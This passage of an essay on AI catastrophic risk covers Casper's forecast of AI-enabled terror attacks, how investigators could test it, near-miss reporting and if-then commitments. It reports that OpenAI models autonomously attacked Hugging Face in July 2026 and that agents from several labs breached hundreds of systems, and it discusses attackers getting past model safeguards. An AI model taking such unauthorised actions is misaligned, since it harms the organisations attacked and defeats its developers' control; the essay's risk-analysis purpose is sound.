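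In an interview for Harvard's news site, Casper defined a major event as a terrorist incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. He took these thresholds from laws on advanced AI. He predicted that a very large AI-enabled attack would probably involve either an open-weight model or a closed one with poor safeguards, according to Pazzanese (2026), in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*

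The prediction fits what happened with deepfakes, where abusers used Stable Diffusion and Grok much more than DALL-E 2. But it is harder to falsify than it sounds. If a terrorist got decisive help from a closed model, many people would conclude from the attack itself that the safeguards had been poor, and then no attack could count against the prediction. To test it, investigators need a measure of the safeguards from before the attack, such as how long expert testers took to get past them. Casper and Kamachee also wrote the study of video deepfakes, so their forecast for weapons does not independently support the lessons they drew from it.

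After a real attack, the useful question would be which of several things had happened.

| What investigators find | What it would mean for the lessons from deepfakes |
|---|---|
| The attacker used an open model released without well-known safeguards | Strong support: choices before release mattered again |
| The attacker retrained an open model that its developer had filtered carefully | Support for doubts about filtering, against hopes that it works better for weapons |
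| The attacker got past strong safeguards on a closed model | Evidence against treating open release as the main danger |
| A website or supplier had ignored specific warnings | Support: the same thing happened with undressing tools |
| Governments shared warnings early and limited the damage | Evidence against the argument from the easier case |
| The attacker would have succeeded without AI | No evidence either way about safeguards on models |

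One attack would give defenders only one case to learn from, and investigators might never find out which model the attacker had used. Years without an attack would be evidence against the most alarming forecasts, especially if capable open models had been available throughout, but would not show whether the yearly risk was 0.1% or 1%.

An attack that just passed Casper's threshold would be terrible, but society could survive it and learn from it. He hopes the pre-mortem will help prevent the first attack or, failing that, lead to a better-informed debate afterwards so that there is no second or third. Society can learn this way if the first large attack is much smaller than the worst possible one, as it probably would be with bombs and many cyber attacks. An outbreak of a transmissible pathogen may either die out before anyone notices or grow until governments stop it, so there may be no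 moderate disaster to learn from.

### Learning from near misses

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face announced that it had detected an autonomous cyber attack on its systems. Days later, OpenAI revealed that its models had carried out the attack (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #78*). By October, according to Pazzanese, agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had breached hundreds of corporate and government systems. She also writes that OpenAI had announced a pause in training its most advanced models because of safety concerns.

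A failure that kills nobody can therefore change a company's behaviour. The companies learned more from these incidents about containing their own agents than about stopping malicious customers, but the incidents also showed what the models could do to real organisations. Nobody outside OpenAI could learn from the attack until Hugging Face detected it, and an incident may never become public if no victim notices it.

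Aviation deals with this problem by making it safe for pilots to report their mistakes. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to send confidential reports to a system run by NASA, and those who do so promptly usually avoid a penalty if the mistake was unintentional. AI companies and DNA suppliers could report blocked conversations and refused orders in a similar way, leaving out the dangerous details. Anthropic's publication of its five biological cases was a small voluntary step in this direction.

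Researchers can also use near misses to estimate the risk of a disaster that has never happened. Suppose 20 people a year try to make a biological weapon, one in ten gets the materials, and one in 20 of those can do the laboratory work. On average, one person would succeed every ten years. Researchers could measure the share who get the materials by sending harmless test orders to suppliers, and the share who can do the laboratory work by running trials like Active Site's. This method would underestimate the risk if people who were good at one step tended to be good at the other, which seems likely.

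However, people can draw the wrong lesson from near misses. In experiments in 2008, the management researchers Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley found that people who knew about earlier near misses took more risk than people who did not, because the danger seemed smaller when nothing bad had happened. A report of a blocked attack should therefore include how close the attack came to succeeding and which defence stopped it, or readers may simply be reassured that the system worked.

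Exercises can cover events that have never come close to happening. Carpenter and colleagues divide catastrophes into those that nobody has imagined, those that have been imagined but not seen, and those that have occurred. They want permanent teams to write detailed scenarios, which moves events from the first group to the second. Insurance specialists would then estimate each scenario's likelihood and cost, and decision-makers would combine the results.

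An existing American programme requires insurers to estimate their losses from invented terrorist attacks, such as a radioactive car bomb in Atlanta. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) urges the federal government to do the same for severe AI risks. The programme is a better precedent for estimating costs than for estimating probabilities, because insurers in the Atlanta exercise had to assume that the bomb had exploded. A vivid story can also make an unlikely event seem likely, which is a good reason for the paper's advice to keep the people who write the scenarios separate from those who price them.

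An exercise can reveal a weakness without leading anyone to fix it. From January to August 2019, the US health department ran Crimson Contagion, a rehearsal of its response to an imaginary new influenza virus spreading from China. The exercise showed that agencies were unsure who was in charge and that the country could not quickly make enough protective equipment. Covid-19 exposed the same problems a few months later. There had been no victims to create political pressure for fixing them, and a few months was too short to do much.

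Governments and companies can make up for the missing pressure by deciding in advance what will make them act. The AI policy writer Holden Karnofsky proposed such "if-then" commitments in 2024. For example, a developer might promise that if tests show its model can guide novices through making a pathogen, it will not release the weights until specified defences are in place. The test result would then prompt action, as victims' testimony did for deepfakes, provided that someone other than the developer can enforce the promise.
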